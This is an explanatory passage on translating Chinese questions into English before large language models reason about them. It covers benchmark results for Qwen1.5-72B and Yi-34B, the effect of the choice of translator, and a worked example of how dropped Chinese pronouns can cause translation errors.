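With Google Translate, Qwen1.5-72B scored slightly lower than when it reasoned in Chinese, and Yi-34B scored 6 points higher. Liu and colleagues report a gain for both models, but they compare translation with a Chinese prompt that didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning. The choice of translator mattered much more. With NLLB, Qwen1.5-72B scored 24 points lower than when it reasoned in Chinese.

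MGSM gives this method an advantage it would not have on questions originally written in Chinese. MGSM's Chinese questions are translations from English, so translating them back largely restores the originals, including names and situations familiar from English textbooks.

Translating first works less well on questions originally written in Chinese. When Liu and colleagues used Chinese exam questions on language and social science, it lowered the scores of both models. In CHARM, translation also hurt Chinese-oriented models, but only on Chinese topics. For real requests from Chinese users, GPT-4o as grader chose ChatGPT's replies to the original Chinese more often than its replies to a translation. For Llama-2-70B, a 2023 model trained mainly on English, it chose the replies to the translation more often.

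Translation can fail even when a question requires no local knowledge, because Chinese often omits pronouns that English needs. An invented example is 小红有10支笔，给了小明4支，后来又买了2支。小红现在有几支？ ("Xiaohong has 10 pens, gave Xiaoming 4, and later bought 2 more. How many does Xiaohong have now?") The Chinese omits who bought the last 2 pens, but a reader will understand that it was Xiaohong, so she has 8. If the translator writes "he later bought 2 more", the buyer becomes Xiaoming and the answer becomes 6.

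*How Much Do LLMs Know About Chinese Zero Pronouns?* (2026) found that language models mistranslated most omitted pronouns in plain Chinese text, but did much better when the researchers marked where the pronouns were missing. Unlike a model working directly from the Chinese, a model that sees only the English translation cannot return to the original sentence if its first reading fails. *SoT* (2025) found that translation errors carried over into later reasoning steps.
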